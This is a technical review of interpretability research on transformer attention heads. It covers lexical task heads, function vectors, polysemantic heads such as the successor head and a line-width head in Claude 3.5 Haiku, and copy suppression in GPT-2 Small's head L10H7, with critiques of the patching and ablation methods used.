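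Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, also share many lexical task heads, while less similar ones, such as translation, often use other heads. Head 16.25 is on the lists for both capitals and producers, but it writes "cities" for one and "companies" for the other. As with the heads that Pandey found for facts and opinions, finding the same head in both tasks doesn't show that it writes the same thing in each. Whether naming the current task counts as one role or as a different role in each task depends on how broadly one defines a role.

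Within a task, the heads on both lists decode to similar words in both styles. But this agreement is partly a result of the selection, because a head is listed only if it produces words from the same set $D$. Better evidence has to come from the effects of the heads' outputs.

### Moving the output between prompts

For the role test, Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "Japan:", which contain no information about the task. They ran the model on many capital prompts in one style and averaged each lexical task head's output at the last token. Then they multiplied the averages by a scaling factor, $s$, and inserted them into the run on "Japan:". If $H$ is the set of lexical task heads and $\bar h_t$ is a head's average output on source prompts for task $t$, the patched run is

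$$M\big(\text{"Japan:"};\; h \leftarrow s\,\bar h_t \;\text{ for every } h \in H\big)$$

Averaging over many countries removes most of what is specific to any one answer, so the patch should carry information about the task but not the word "Tokyo". The researchers kept the patched heads and the target prompts the same and changed only the source of the averages:

| Source of the averages | Example of a source prompt | Effect on accuracy for capitals |
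|---|---|---|
| Instruction prompts, same task | "The capital city of Japan is" | Large increase |
| Example prompts, same task | "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | Similar increase |
| Instruction prompts, related task | "The currency used in Japan is" | No comparable increase |

The increase was similar for several wordings of the instruction. Across the 17 tasks, the patches recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's task performance. For tasks near the bottom of that range, most of the information about the task must reach the answer another way. The researchers therefore describe the lexical task heads as only part of how the model represents a task.

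They also examined how the lexical task heads affect later heads that decode to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo", which they call retrieval heads. When they took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and inserted stronger outputs from the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads decoded to the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. This supports the third part of the proposed role, in which the lexical task heads guide what kind of information later heads retrieve.

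### Why the related-task control is necessary

Without the currency prompts, the similar increases from the two prompting styles would be much weaker evidence of a shared role. The heads might signal only that the prompt calls for a fact, and "Tokyo" might be the fact about Japan that the model retrieves most easily. Outputs from instruction and example prompts would then raise accuracy equally without containing any information about capitals. But outputs from currency prompts would raise it too, because those prompts also call for a fact. The currency control therefore counts against this explanation and against the possibility that any strong output from these heads would raise accuracy.

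The control also distinguishes using the same heads from having those heads output the same content. The capital and currency tasks share some lexical task heads, so if using the same heads were enough, the currency outputs should have had at least part of the effect.

This comparison would be cleaner if the researchers had patched only the heads that the two tasks share. They patched all the lexical task heads for capitals, and some of these may carry no task information on currency prompts. Those heads would contribute little even if the shared heads wrote exactly the same thing in both tasks.

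A failed patch is also less informative than one that produces a predicted change. If the heads specify the task, patching in their outputs from currency prompts should make the model answer "yen" after "Japan:". Measuring how often this happens would test whether the currency outputs work but carry different information.

It is also unclear whether the heads specify the task or only the type of answer. "Cities" would describe the task of naming a country's second-largest city as well as it describes the task of naming its capital. Head 16.25 also decodes to "countries" when the model has to say where a park is, and in all of these cases the word fits the category of the answer. This resembles the second hypothesis in the invented lemon example, where the head signals a category and later heads find the item. Currency prompts can't distinguish the two possibilities, because both the task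 and the type of answer differ from those in capital prompts. A better test would use the heads' outputs from prompts about second-largest cities. If these made the model answer "Tokyo" after "Japan:" as often as outputs from capital prompts do, the heads would probably be signaling only that the answer is a city. Other heads do seem to describe a relation. Head 13.22, for example, decodes to "opposite" for antonyms.

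### What the scaling factor leaves uncertain

A scaling factor of 1 corresponds to a head's average output in ordinary runs, and a higher factor exaggerates that signal. The choice of factor can greatly change what the model writes. Yang and colleagues identified heads that decode to "Python" and inserted their scaled outputs while the model was solving programming problems in JavaScript. In one example, the model continued in JavaScript with a factor of 1, switched to Python with a factor of 6, and repeated the word "Python" with a factor of 10. Over the full set of problems, it produced Python about 90% of the time with a moderate factor.

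In the example with a factor of 6, the model wrote "Python" in a comment and then continued with Python code. The heads' output may therefore have made the word itself more likely, and the model then followed what it had just written. This would differ from the mechanism proposed for capitals, where the heads direct later heads to the answer.

The code problems are a harder test than "Japan:" because the prompt already points strongly toward JavaScript. A lower amplification factor might be enough when the prompt gives no competing information. As in the color experiment, though, results that depend on amplification are evidence that a response can be evoked, but not that the heads play that role when they aren't amplified.

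Amplification also makes side effects more likely. Grant and colleagues give the example of patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, which could push activations far from anything the model normally computes. Liu and Chen cite work showing that estimates from patching also include interactions between components, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. A high factor could also hide differences between prompting styles. Even if one style's output is half as strong as the other's, both might raise accuracy to its maximum with enough amplification.

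The evidence that the model relies on these heads in ordinary runs is mainly correlational. On prompts the model answered correctly, more of the lexical task heads were active and their outputs were larger on average. Adding examples to a prompt also increased both measures, and in 14 of the 17 tasks output strength rose with accuracy.

Misleading examples had the opposite effect. One prompt pairs "Siri" with "Apple" and the missile "Hwasong-6" with "North Korea", then asks about "Bluesmobile", a car from a film. The intended answer is the car's maker, "Dodge", but the second example also fits the task of naming a country, and the model answered "America". On prompts like this, fewer heads decoded to words for companies, and the heads that decode to words for countries were more active. This fits the proposed role, but ablating the heads on ordinary prompts would test more directly whether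 the model needs them.

### What the choice of words leaves uncertain

Which heads count as lexical task heads depends on which words the researchers accept as descriptions of the task. Some of their word lists are broad. The one for musical instruments includes "device" and "apparatus", and the one for companies includes "institution". In another experiment, the model had to pick the even number from a list of two numbers. The heads identified for this task decode to words such as "pair" and "two", which could describe the list just as well as the rule.

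Yang and colleagues checked for this problem by having three language models write alternative lists. Using these lists, they found comparable sets of heads, so the results are less likely to depend on one group's vocabulary. They acknowledge that their method can still miss heads that describe a task in a form no word list would match.

The output's effect may also not come from the decoded words. A head's output is a vector with thousands of dimensions. Its ten highest-scoring tokens reflect only part of that vector, and later heads might respond to another part. Researchers could test this by inserting only the part of the output that lies along the direction for "cities" and checking whether accuracy for capitals still rises.

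### Function vectors

A similar test exists for function vectors, an earlier proposal for how models represent tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) selected heads by their effect on the answer instead of by the words they decode to. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which made the task unclear, and inserted each head's average output from prompts with correct examples. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads that helped most. Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

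The function vector for capitals decodes to possible answers, such as "Moscow" and "Paris", rather than to a description of the task. Todd and colleagues built new vectors that matched only the top 100 decoded tokens. Accuracy fell from 83% with the original vector to 58% for capitals, and from 48% to 5% for antonyms. Nadaf (2026) found in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that even function vectors with over 90% accuracy can decode to incoherent words. The decoded words are therefore a poor guide to what a function vector does.

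Function vectors also differ more between prompting styles. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extracted them from instructions as well as examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only four in common. Vectors that combined the heads from one style with the outputs recorded in the other worked less well than vectors that took both from the same style.

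These results are compatible with the 73% overlap because the two methods select different heads. Yang and colleagues found that the heads they identified were largely separate from the 20 most important function vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model can use one set of heads in both prompting styles and another set mainly in one of them.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split when they varied the format of the examples. They selected one set of heads by causal effect and another by how consistently the heads' outputs grouped prompts by concept, such as "antonym", across formats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 heads in each set shared one head.

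The researchers then added the combined output of each set of heads to prompts that asked for the opposite of "salty". In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the consistent heads promoted "sweet" whether they came from English, French or multiple-choice prompts. The function vector from English prompts also promoted "sweet", but the one from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted an opening bracket. The function vectors therefore carried information about the format as well as the concept. However, the more consistent heads usually had a smaller effect on the answer.

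## Attention heads found to have several unrelated jobs

Polysemantic heads do unrelated things in different contexts, so no single description fits everything they do. A head that writes "cities" in one task and "companies" in another can still have one broad role, such as naming the task.

### Two jobs in one prompt

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites an early example from a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. In 2023, researchers studied how this model completes the documentation of a Python function. The function's definition lists its arguments, for example "load, size, files, last", and the documentation describes them in the same order, on lines that start with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should predict "files".

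Head 1.4 acts at two points in this circuit. At the comma after "size" in the definition, it acts as a "fuzzy previous-token head", attending to the last few tokens, including "size". At the final ":param", it acts as an induction head, attending to "size" because that word followed the previous ":param". Later heads match these two pieces of information to find the argument that comes after "size" in the definition.

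The researchers found both uses by activation patching. They replaced the argument names in either the definition or the documentation with random words, then inserted each head's output from the altered prompt into the normal run, one position at a time. Patching head 1.4 at the comma hurt the prediction when the definition had changed, and patching it at the final ":param" hurt the prediction when the documentation had changed.

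These patches show what information the head moves, but not that it selects tokens in two different ways, so the researchers wrote short prompts in which the same token appears before and after three unrelated words. From the last token, an induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a previous-token head would attend to the third. When the repeated token was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests it was inactive.

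In a follow-up, researchers examined the same head on 5,000 samples of the model's training data, which included web text and code. The samples gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each token. They classified a row if simple, predefined behaviors accounted for at least 95% of its attention, and otherwise labeled it "unknown". The categories were attention to the last few tokens, a mix of previous-token and induction behavior, and inactivity.

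Previous-token behavior was the most common, followed by inactive and unknown rows. Many unknown rows still had a clear pattern. About 87% of rows were unknown for two tokens that begin an indented line of code. The researchers think most of these unknown rows show attention to the start of an earlier line with deeper indentation, which would be a third behavior.

The classification describes only where the head attends, so the researchers also tested whether each behavior affects the model's predictions. They built prompts for each one and forced the head to attend only to the start marker, at one position at a time. The table shows the results at the position where the behavior occurs:

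| Behavior | Prompts | Correct token ranked first, before and after | Average probability of correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect. This is better evidence than ablating the head everywhere would give, because it ties the damage to the position where the head shows a particular behavior. The forced attention also resembles the head's attention when it is inactive, so the intervention is less likely to produce unusual activations.

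The evidence is mainly about what the head responds to, which is the first part of a role. In all three cases, the head might write the same kind of output, a copy of information about the token it attends to. The researchers did not work out how the head produces the different behaviors.

### Copying digits and completing web addresses

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for multiple roles in all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a common type of sparse dictionary method. They trained one for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined end to end into a single vector. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has 12 slices, one for each head. The relative length of a slice estimates how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$:

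$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The researchers examined the texts that activated each head's ten highest-scoring features. The features for head 10.2 included two unrelated patterns. Some involved copying a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" is followed later by "Image 5/8". Others involved helping to predict the random-looking string of letters and digits (in base64 format) that follows "pic.twitter.com/" in web addresses.

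To confirm this without relying on the autoencoder, they created an artificial dataset for each task. In one, the text contains a noun and a digit, then filler, then the same noun, and the model has to predict the digit. In the other, the model has to predict a random identifier at the end of a shortened web address. They ablated each head in layer 10 in turn and measured the change in loss, which rises when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. On both datasets, ablating head 10.2 increased the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

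The comparison with the other heads shows that head 10.2 is unusually important for both tasks. Concluding that it does different things in them requires a further inference, based on the features and on how much the tasks differ. Copying can't explain the result for web addresses, because a random identifier doesn't appear earlier in the prompt and the model can only predict what kind of characters will follow. But a general tendency to promote digits and short strings of characters might help with both tasks. Patching in the head's output from a prompt with a different digit would test this, because the model should switch to the new digit if the head copies digits.

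### The 90% estimate

Kissane and colleagues found that 14 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small had top ten features that were all closely related. They concluded that about 90% of the model's heads do at least two different tasks.

This estimate could be too low. Ten features is a small sample, and the score that ranks them is only approximate. If a head has one dominant role and several minor ones, the dominant role could fill the list. The researchers therefore consider a list with a single theme only weak evidence that a head has a single role.

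The estimate could also be too high, because a head with several features may have only one role. The autoencoders found hundreds of induction features, each for a different word. One, for example, predicts "board" when the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text. A head that writes many of these features may only be doing induction. The researchers allowed for this in clear cases. They treated head 8.1 as possibly having a single role because all ten of its features involve copying prepositions, even though the prepositions differ.

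Other cases were less clear. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the subject of the text and promote related words. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because some of the subjects are unrelated, but acknowledged it could be a general context head. They left another eight heads off the list of 14 because one or two of each head's features didn't fit its main theme. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on how broadly one defines a role.

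It also doesn't give the probability that a head shared by two circuits changes its role between them. Researchers often compare two tasks because the tasks seem to require similar steps, which makes a shared head more likely to do the same job in both. Some roles found on narrow tasks also match a head's wider behavior. For example, head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit, has features that mostly involve copying, usually of names.

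### The next item in a sequence, and acronyms

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They identified these heads from their weights. For each token in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters, they calculated which tokens a head would promote if it attended only to that token. A head counts as a successor head if it promotes the correct next item above all others in the sequence for more than half of the tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 (head 0 in layer 12) had the highest score, about eight times that of the next head.

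To see what else this head does, the researchers ran the model on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and checked whether the loss increased. They then sorted the cases where the head had helped:

| Behavior | Rule for counting a case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token follows one of the five tokens the head attends to most | "15" after "14- and" |
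| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the token the head attends to most | "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (" |
| Copying | The next token is one of the five tokens the head attends to most | A word repeated from earlier |
| Greater-than | The next token comes later in a sequence than one of those five, but not directly after it | "third" when the head attends to "first" |

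When the researchers replaced the head's contribution with its value from random text instead of its average, succession accounted for 33% of the loss reduction, acronyms and copying for 11% each, and greater-than cases for 10%. So at least a third of the head's benefit came from outside these four categories.

Some of the four roles may not be separate. The head's weights favor later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so its greater-than behavior may be a side effect of succession. The acronym behavior is harder to explain this way, because "Test" has no successor and the head promotes a token ending in "T" rather than in the next letter.

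The rule for acronyms depends on which token the head attends to and which token comes next, so some matches could be coincidences. Changing "Test" to "Data" and checking whether the head now promotes "MD" would be a more direct test. However, the researchers counted only cases where the head had improved the prediction, so coincidence is less likely to explain all the matches.

Gould and colleagues also collected 64 prompts from numbered lists, and L12H0 was the most important head for the correct answer in every one. A researcher who studied only those prompts would have good evidence that L12H0 is a successor head, but no reason to expect it to be important for acronyms.

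### A line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A more recent example comes from Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, which introduces an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads across a wide range of text. They used it on a head that had already been linked to one task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In the earlier work, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. It keeps track of how many characters the current line contains and estimates how close it is to the limit. The head helps by computing the line width. On ordinary text, it has three behaviors:

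| Behavior | Example | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | The end of a line | From a newline to the previous newline |
| Years | "1776", which the model reads as "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Split words | "interpretability", which the model reads as "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

The researchers first noticed these behaviors, which accounted for most of the examples, in the attention patterns. To check whether the head's queries, keys and outputs also differed between behaviors, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviors formed separate clusters in all three sets.

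Years and split words appear to be separate jobs, although both could involve putting together the pieces of something that the model reads as separate tokens. They fall into separate clusters, and in an analysis of the head's weights, the features most strongly linked to a feature for years were all about years. Even if they were one job, it wouldn't cover line width.

However, these are observations of the head rather than interventions on it. Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, because vectors can differ along directions that have no effect on where the head attends. As a stronger test, they propose replacing the head with three heads, one for each behavior, and checking whether together they reproduce the original output, but they haven't yet done this. Ablating the head on prompts for each behavior would be an easier first step, and would show whether the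 model needs all three behaviors.

They did test the years behavior by changing the year in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for 1987 to 1999, although the attention patterns and features had suggested that it covered the whole range. So a roughly correct label can still lead to wrong predictions within a single behavior.

A second head in the same model shows that a head can respond to different inputs without having different roles. Earlier work had found that this head selects the answer in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it is also active in other contexts, including sentiment classification and dialogue, with a different set of features each time. Its vectors formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, which is evidence against polysemanticity despite the varied features. The head's weights also give similar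 keys to features that are almost orthogonal in the residual stream, so the head treats those features as similar. In every example the researchers examined, the head copied content from the token it attended to.

Their best guess is that the head has one role, which is to find content the model has marked as relevant and repeat it. They are unsure because they can't describe this role precisely enough to test it on new examples. Similarly, other researchers have argued that several reported roles of a suppression head in GPT-2 Small are the same role.

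Researchers can now look for such cases in more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, using the public pages that Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

### Why ablating a shared head is ambiguous

Ablating a polysemantic head removes all of its roles at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that the damage therefore doesn't show which function the head serves. Ablating L12H0, for example, would probably hurt predictions of both list numbers and acronyms. A researcher who found the head in the circuits for both tasks could easily mistake that overlap for evidence that it does the same job in each.

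Patching can show when a role found on one task's prompts doesn't hold on another's. If L12H0 follows the rule "promote the next item", changing "6" to "8" in a numbered list should make it promote "9" instead of "7". The rule doesn't cover changing "Test" to "Data" in a product name. If that change altered the head's output in a regular way, the researchers would need a second rule to explain it, and the head's presence in both circuits would be only locational reuse.

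The position where a head acts also matters. If the Python circuit is recorded only as a list of heads, head 1.4 appears once even though it does two jobs. The comparison of image and text questions avoided this problem at the question and answer positions by counting a head at each position as a separate component. That method wouldn't separate the roles of a head that does different jobs at the same position in different prompts.

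### Separating roles with finer units

A head's output is a vector with many dimensions, so it can write unrelated information along different directions. Luger and colleagues note that later components can distinguish the roles using the head's output alone. A neuron can't separate its roles this way because it always writes along the same direction. If researchers can identify the directions for each role, they can intervene on one role and leave the others in place.

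Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders offer one way to do this. They rewrite the combined output of a layer's heads, $z$, as a sum of features:

$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder does not capture. Researchers could remove only head 10.2's slices of the digit-copying features instead of ablating the whole head. If the head has two separate roles, this should raise the loss for digits but not for web addresses, and removing the web-address features should raise it only for web addresses. If both tasks depend on the same features, either removal should raise the loss for both.

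Kissane and colleagues studied the IOI circuit by ablating single features, though they did not try to separate the roles of one polysemantic head. Hundreds of features in layer 5, which contains induction heads, were active at the second mention of the repeated name. When the researchers removed these features one at a time, three of the removals clearly reduced the logit difference. Those three features indicate that a word is a repeat and whether its first mention came before or after "and".

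The researchers tested this interpretation by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the same position. When the inserted outputs came from prompts with different names and extra filler text, but the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When they came from prompts that differed only by using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained. The position signal that Wang and colleagues found therefore depends on the word "and", which ablating whole heads would not have shown.

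On IOI prompts, the autoencoders did not reproduce the outputs of the later layers well enough to study the inhibition and name mover heads. They can also split one role into many features, which a researcher could mistake for several roles. Luger and colleagues point out that methods of this kind tend to split copying and succession this way, because a head doing either job writes a different output for each word.

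Other methods start from the weights. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the matrices of GPT-2 Small's heads into simple pieces, as Merullo and colleagues did for the inhibition signal. They then learned which pieces the model needs for a task. With only about 9% of the pieces kept for IOI, the model made the same prediction as the full model in 77% of cases.

In head 9.6, another name mover, one piece responds strongly to the first token of the text, a second separates names from actions such as "went", and a third responds to names generally, often more strongly at their first mention. These could be steps in one job rather than several unrelated ones. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established each piece's causal role.

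In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into pieces that can each span several attention heads. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination. One of the model's heads, L1H1, gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. It also attends to punctuation, newlines and other boundaries in the text.

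The researchers wrote each attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} s_{c,c'}(i,j)$$

Here $c$ is a piece of the query weights, $c'$ is a piece of the key weights, and $s_{c,c'}(i,j)$ is the pair's contribution to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. Previous-token attention comes mainly from one pair, whose key piece is active on almost every token. Attention to boundaries comes from a pair with a different key piece, which matters on only 16% of tokens. Removing the first pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been moderate or strong.

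Both pairs use the same query piece, so ablating it would affect both behaviors, just as ablating a whole polysemantic head does. Removing one pair's contribution instead targets a single behavior. Both pairs also act in several heads at once. For these behaviors, comparing circuits by which heads they contain would use a unit that is too large, because L1H1 contains both behaviors, but also too small, because neither is confined to L1H1.

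## Suppression heads: several reported jobs or one

A head can seem to do different jobs because it has several unrelated roles, or because researchers have described a single role too narrowly. The best-studied example of the second possibility is L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. On three narrow tasks, it appears to do three different things:

| Task | Example | Word whose score L10H7 lowers | Apparent job |
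|---|---|---|---|
| Names (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Opposing the right answer |
| Repeated sequences | "Barack Obama", then later "Barack" | "Obama" | The reverse of an induction head |
| False statements | "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" | "Google" | Supporting the facts |

The third task comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which took facts that GPT-2 Small completes correctly on its own and put a false version in the prompt. The model repeated the false word rather than giving the true one in 96% of cases. L10H7 and another head, L11H10, accounted for about 70% of all the attention heads' contributions in favor of the true answer. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The heads favor the true answer by attending to the false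 word and lowering its score, not by raising the true answer's score.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue that L10H7 has the same main job in all three tasks. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. This makes the model's prediction worse when the word is the right answer, as in the names task, and better when it is wrong.

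### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues use the sentence "All's fair in love and war" as an example. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which leaves "war" as the most likely word. Without the head, the model predicts "love and love".

The head therefore has to match a prediction at the current position with a word at an earlier one. The researchers checked this in the head's weights. Let $u_w$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token $w$, and let $e_w$ be the model's representation of $w$ as an input, after the first MLP block. The two relevant quantities are

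$$\text{attention score} = u_w^\top W_{QK}\, e_{w'} \qquad\qquad \text{change in the logit of } w' = u_{w'}^\top W_O W_V\, e_w$$

One test uses $W_{QK}$, the matrix that compares queries with keys, to measure how strongly the head attends to $w'$ when the model is predicting $w$. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the attention score is highest when $w'$ is the predicted token itself. A second test measures how attending to $w$ changes the model's output score for $w'$. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token is among the ten whose output scores fall most.

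The first result could have a simpler explanation. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, so L10H7 might just attend to earlier copies of the current token. To test this, the researchers replaced the predicted token in the query with the current one, and the match became much weaker.

They also found direct evidence in the names task that the head responds to predictions. When they ablated the main name mover heads, which promote "Mary", L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the score of "Mary" less. These two heads accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation for the ablation. A copy suppression head has less to suppress once the name movers are ablated, whereas a head that simply opposed the right name would have kept lowering that name's score as much as before.

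### Keeping only the proposed role

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of L10H7's behavior the role explains by removing everything else the head does. At each position in ordinary web text, they kept information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that directly lowers the score of the attended token.

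They then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones, using the KL divergence. This is zero if two sets of predictions are identical and increases as they move apart. If $\bar D_{\text{role}}$ is the average divergence with only the proposed role left, and $\bar D_{\text{abl}}$ is the average divergence when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its mean, then

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{role}}}{\bar D_{\text{abl}}}$$

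For example, divergences of 0.02 and 0.10 would give a score of 80%. The actual score was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most.

This is stronger evidence than a set of matching examples, because it covers ordinary text and counts the cases that the proposed role doesn't explain. However, the same kinds of ablation preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but that score should be compared with theirs rather than with zero.

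The share of the head's effect that the role explains also depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in the scores of unlikely words, which are the changes the test tends to discard. When the researchers instead measured the absolute change in the model's loss, the role explained 45%.

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers' own account of the project, adds that they repeatedly looked for cases that resembled copy suppression but that the ablation missed, then adjusted the ablation. This is a reasonable way to develop a hypothesis, but it means the final score does not test a description fixed in advance.

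### What the remaining 23% could be

Some of the remaining 23.1% may be copy suppression in a form that the test doesn't recognize, rather than other jobs done by L10H7. For example, when the head attends to "prisons", the word it suppresses most may be "prison". In 42% of the cases the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant of the attended one, such as a plural or a different capitalization.

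The larger gap in the explanation is what the head responds to. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the directions in the residual stream that correspond to predicted tokens. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. The head evidently also relies on other information at the current position, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what that information represents.

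They raised the figure to 61% by grouping variants of a word together and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. They evaluated the result on text they hadn't used for fitting. The improved description predicts the head's behavior better, but it is a much less simple rule because it contains about 100,000 fitted numbers, two for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

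McDougall and colleagues conclude from this test that L10H7 has other important functions. They note that in 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head attended most to a capitalized word, which suggests that the test missed copy suppression of names. The evidence therefore supports copy suppression as the head's main role but doesn't establish whether it is the only one.

### A true statement in the prompt

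The false-statement task can't distinguish copy suppression from the narrower role of suppressing falsehoods, because the word the model is about to copy is always false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, separated the two by putting true statements in the prompts instead. In the iPhone example, the model would read that Apple developed the iPhone and then complete the same sentence.

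They strengthened L10H7 and L11H10 by multiplying their attention to the stated answer. A factor of 5 had raised the share of true answers from about 4% to 50% on prompts with false statements. When the statement is true, strengthening the heads should make the model less likely to give the right answer if they suppress copying, but not if they suppress falsehoods.

The share of right answers fell steadily as the factor increased, to below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at 10. The heads therefore suppress the stated word whether or not it is true. On the original prompts, strengthening random heads in the same layers by up to a factor of 10 had little effect, so amplification alone probably doesn't explain the result.

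The researchers produced this response by altering the heads' attention, as in the repair of the color task. Ablating the two heads on the prompts with true statements would show whether they also suppress true answers in ordinary runs. If they do, the right answer's score should rise.

### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion, that a suppressing head can change its job between tasks. Wang, who was not involved in the names study, examined candidate function vector heads in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B.

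Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. One task used comparison rules, such as labeling a pair A if its digits add up to more than 7, and the other used divisibility rules. The measure was the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats.

Wang first selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer was large or depended on the example labels. Wang then used path patching between prompts with the same final pair but different rules to find which way each head moved the answer. Heads that moved it toward the right label by at least 5% of the full difference between the prompts were "writers", and those that moved it away by at least 5% were "cancellers".

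These labels predicted the effects of ablation on 500 new prompts for each model and task. Removing the writers lowered the measure by 0.25 to 0.99 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29 nats. Removing the cancellers also improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. However, accuracy before the removal was only 55% to 61%, and guessing would give about 50%, so the cancellers were opposing an ability the models barely had.

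On both rule tasks, head L11.H4 (head 4 in layer 11) of Pythia-410M had the most negative direct contribution of any canceller in the model. Nearly all of this contribution came from the labels in the examples. When Wang ablated the head on prompts with four examples of antonyms, the right answer's logit fell by 0.069. The logit hardly changed on prompts about capitals. Wang concludes that the same components can oppose the answer in one task and support it in another.

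Removing all six cancellers from the comparison task had a much larger effect, lowering the right antonym's logit by 1.56. L11.H4 can't be responsible for most of this drop by itself. It was one of three cancellers in the divisibility task in Pythia-410M, and all three were also among the six. Removing just those three raised the logit by only 0.03. The drop therefore depends on the other three heads, alone or in combination with those three.

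Wang acknowledges that the measures also differ between the tasks. On the rule tasks, Wang compared the right answer with a wrong one, but on antonyms Wang measured only the right answer's logit. A head that raised the logits of all plausible words equally would seem to support the antonym without helping the model choose it.

Even if the measures matched, a change of sign wouldn't show that the head's job had changed. "Writer" and "canceller" describe whether a head's output helps or hurts the right answer, which depends on the task as well as the head. By the same standard, L10H7 would be a canceller in the names task and a writer in the false-statement task, although it suppresses a copied word in both.

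### Choosing a level of description

These four descriptions of L10H7 differ in how broad they are, and they make different predictions:

| Description | Names | False statement | True statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the right name | "Mary" falls | No prediction | No prediction |
| Lowers false statements | No prediction | "Google" falls | "Apple" is unaffected |
| Lowers a predicted word that has already appeared | "Mary" falls | "Google" falls | "Apple" falls |
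| Changes the scores of some words | Some score changes | Some score changes | Some score changes |

The first description applies to only one task, so anyone who relies on it will conclude that the head does a different job in every other task. The last fits every task, but only because no result could contradict it. The third is broad but still makes predictions that could be wrong.

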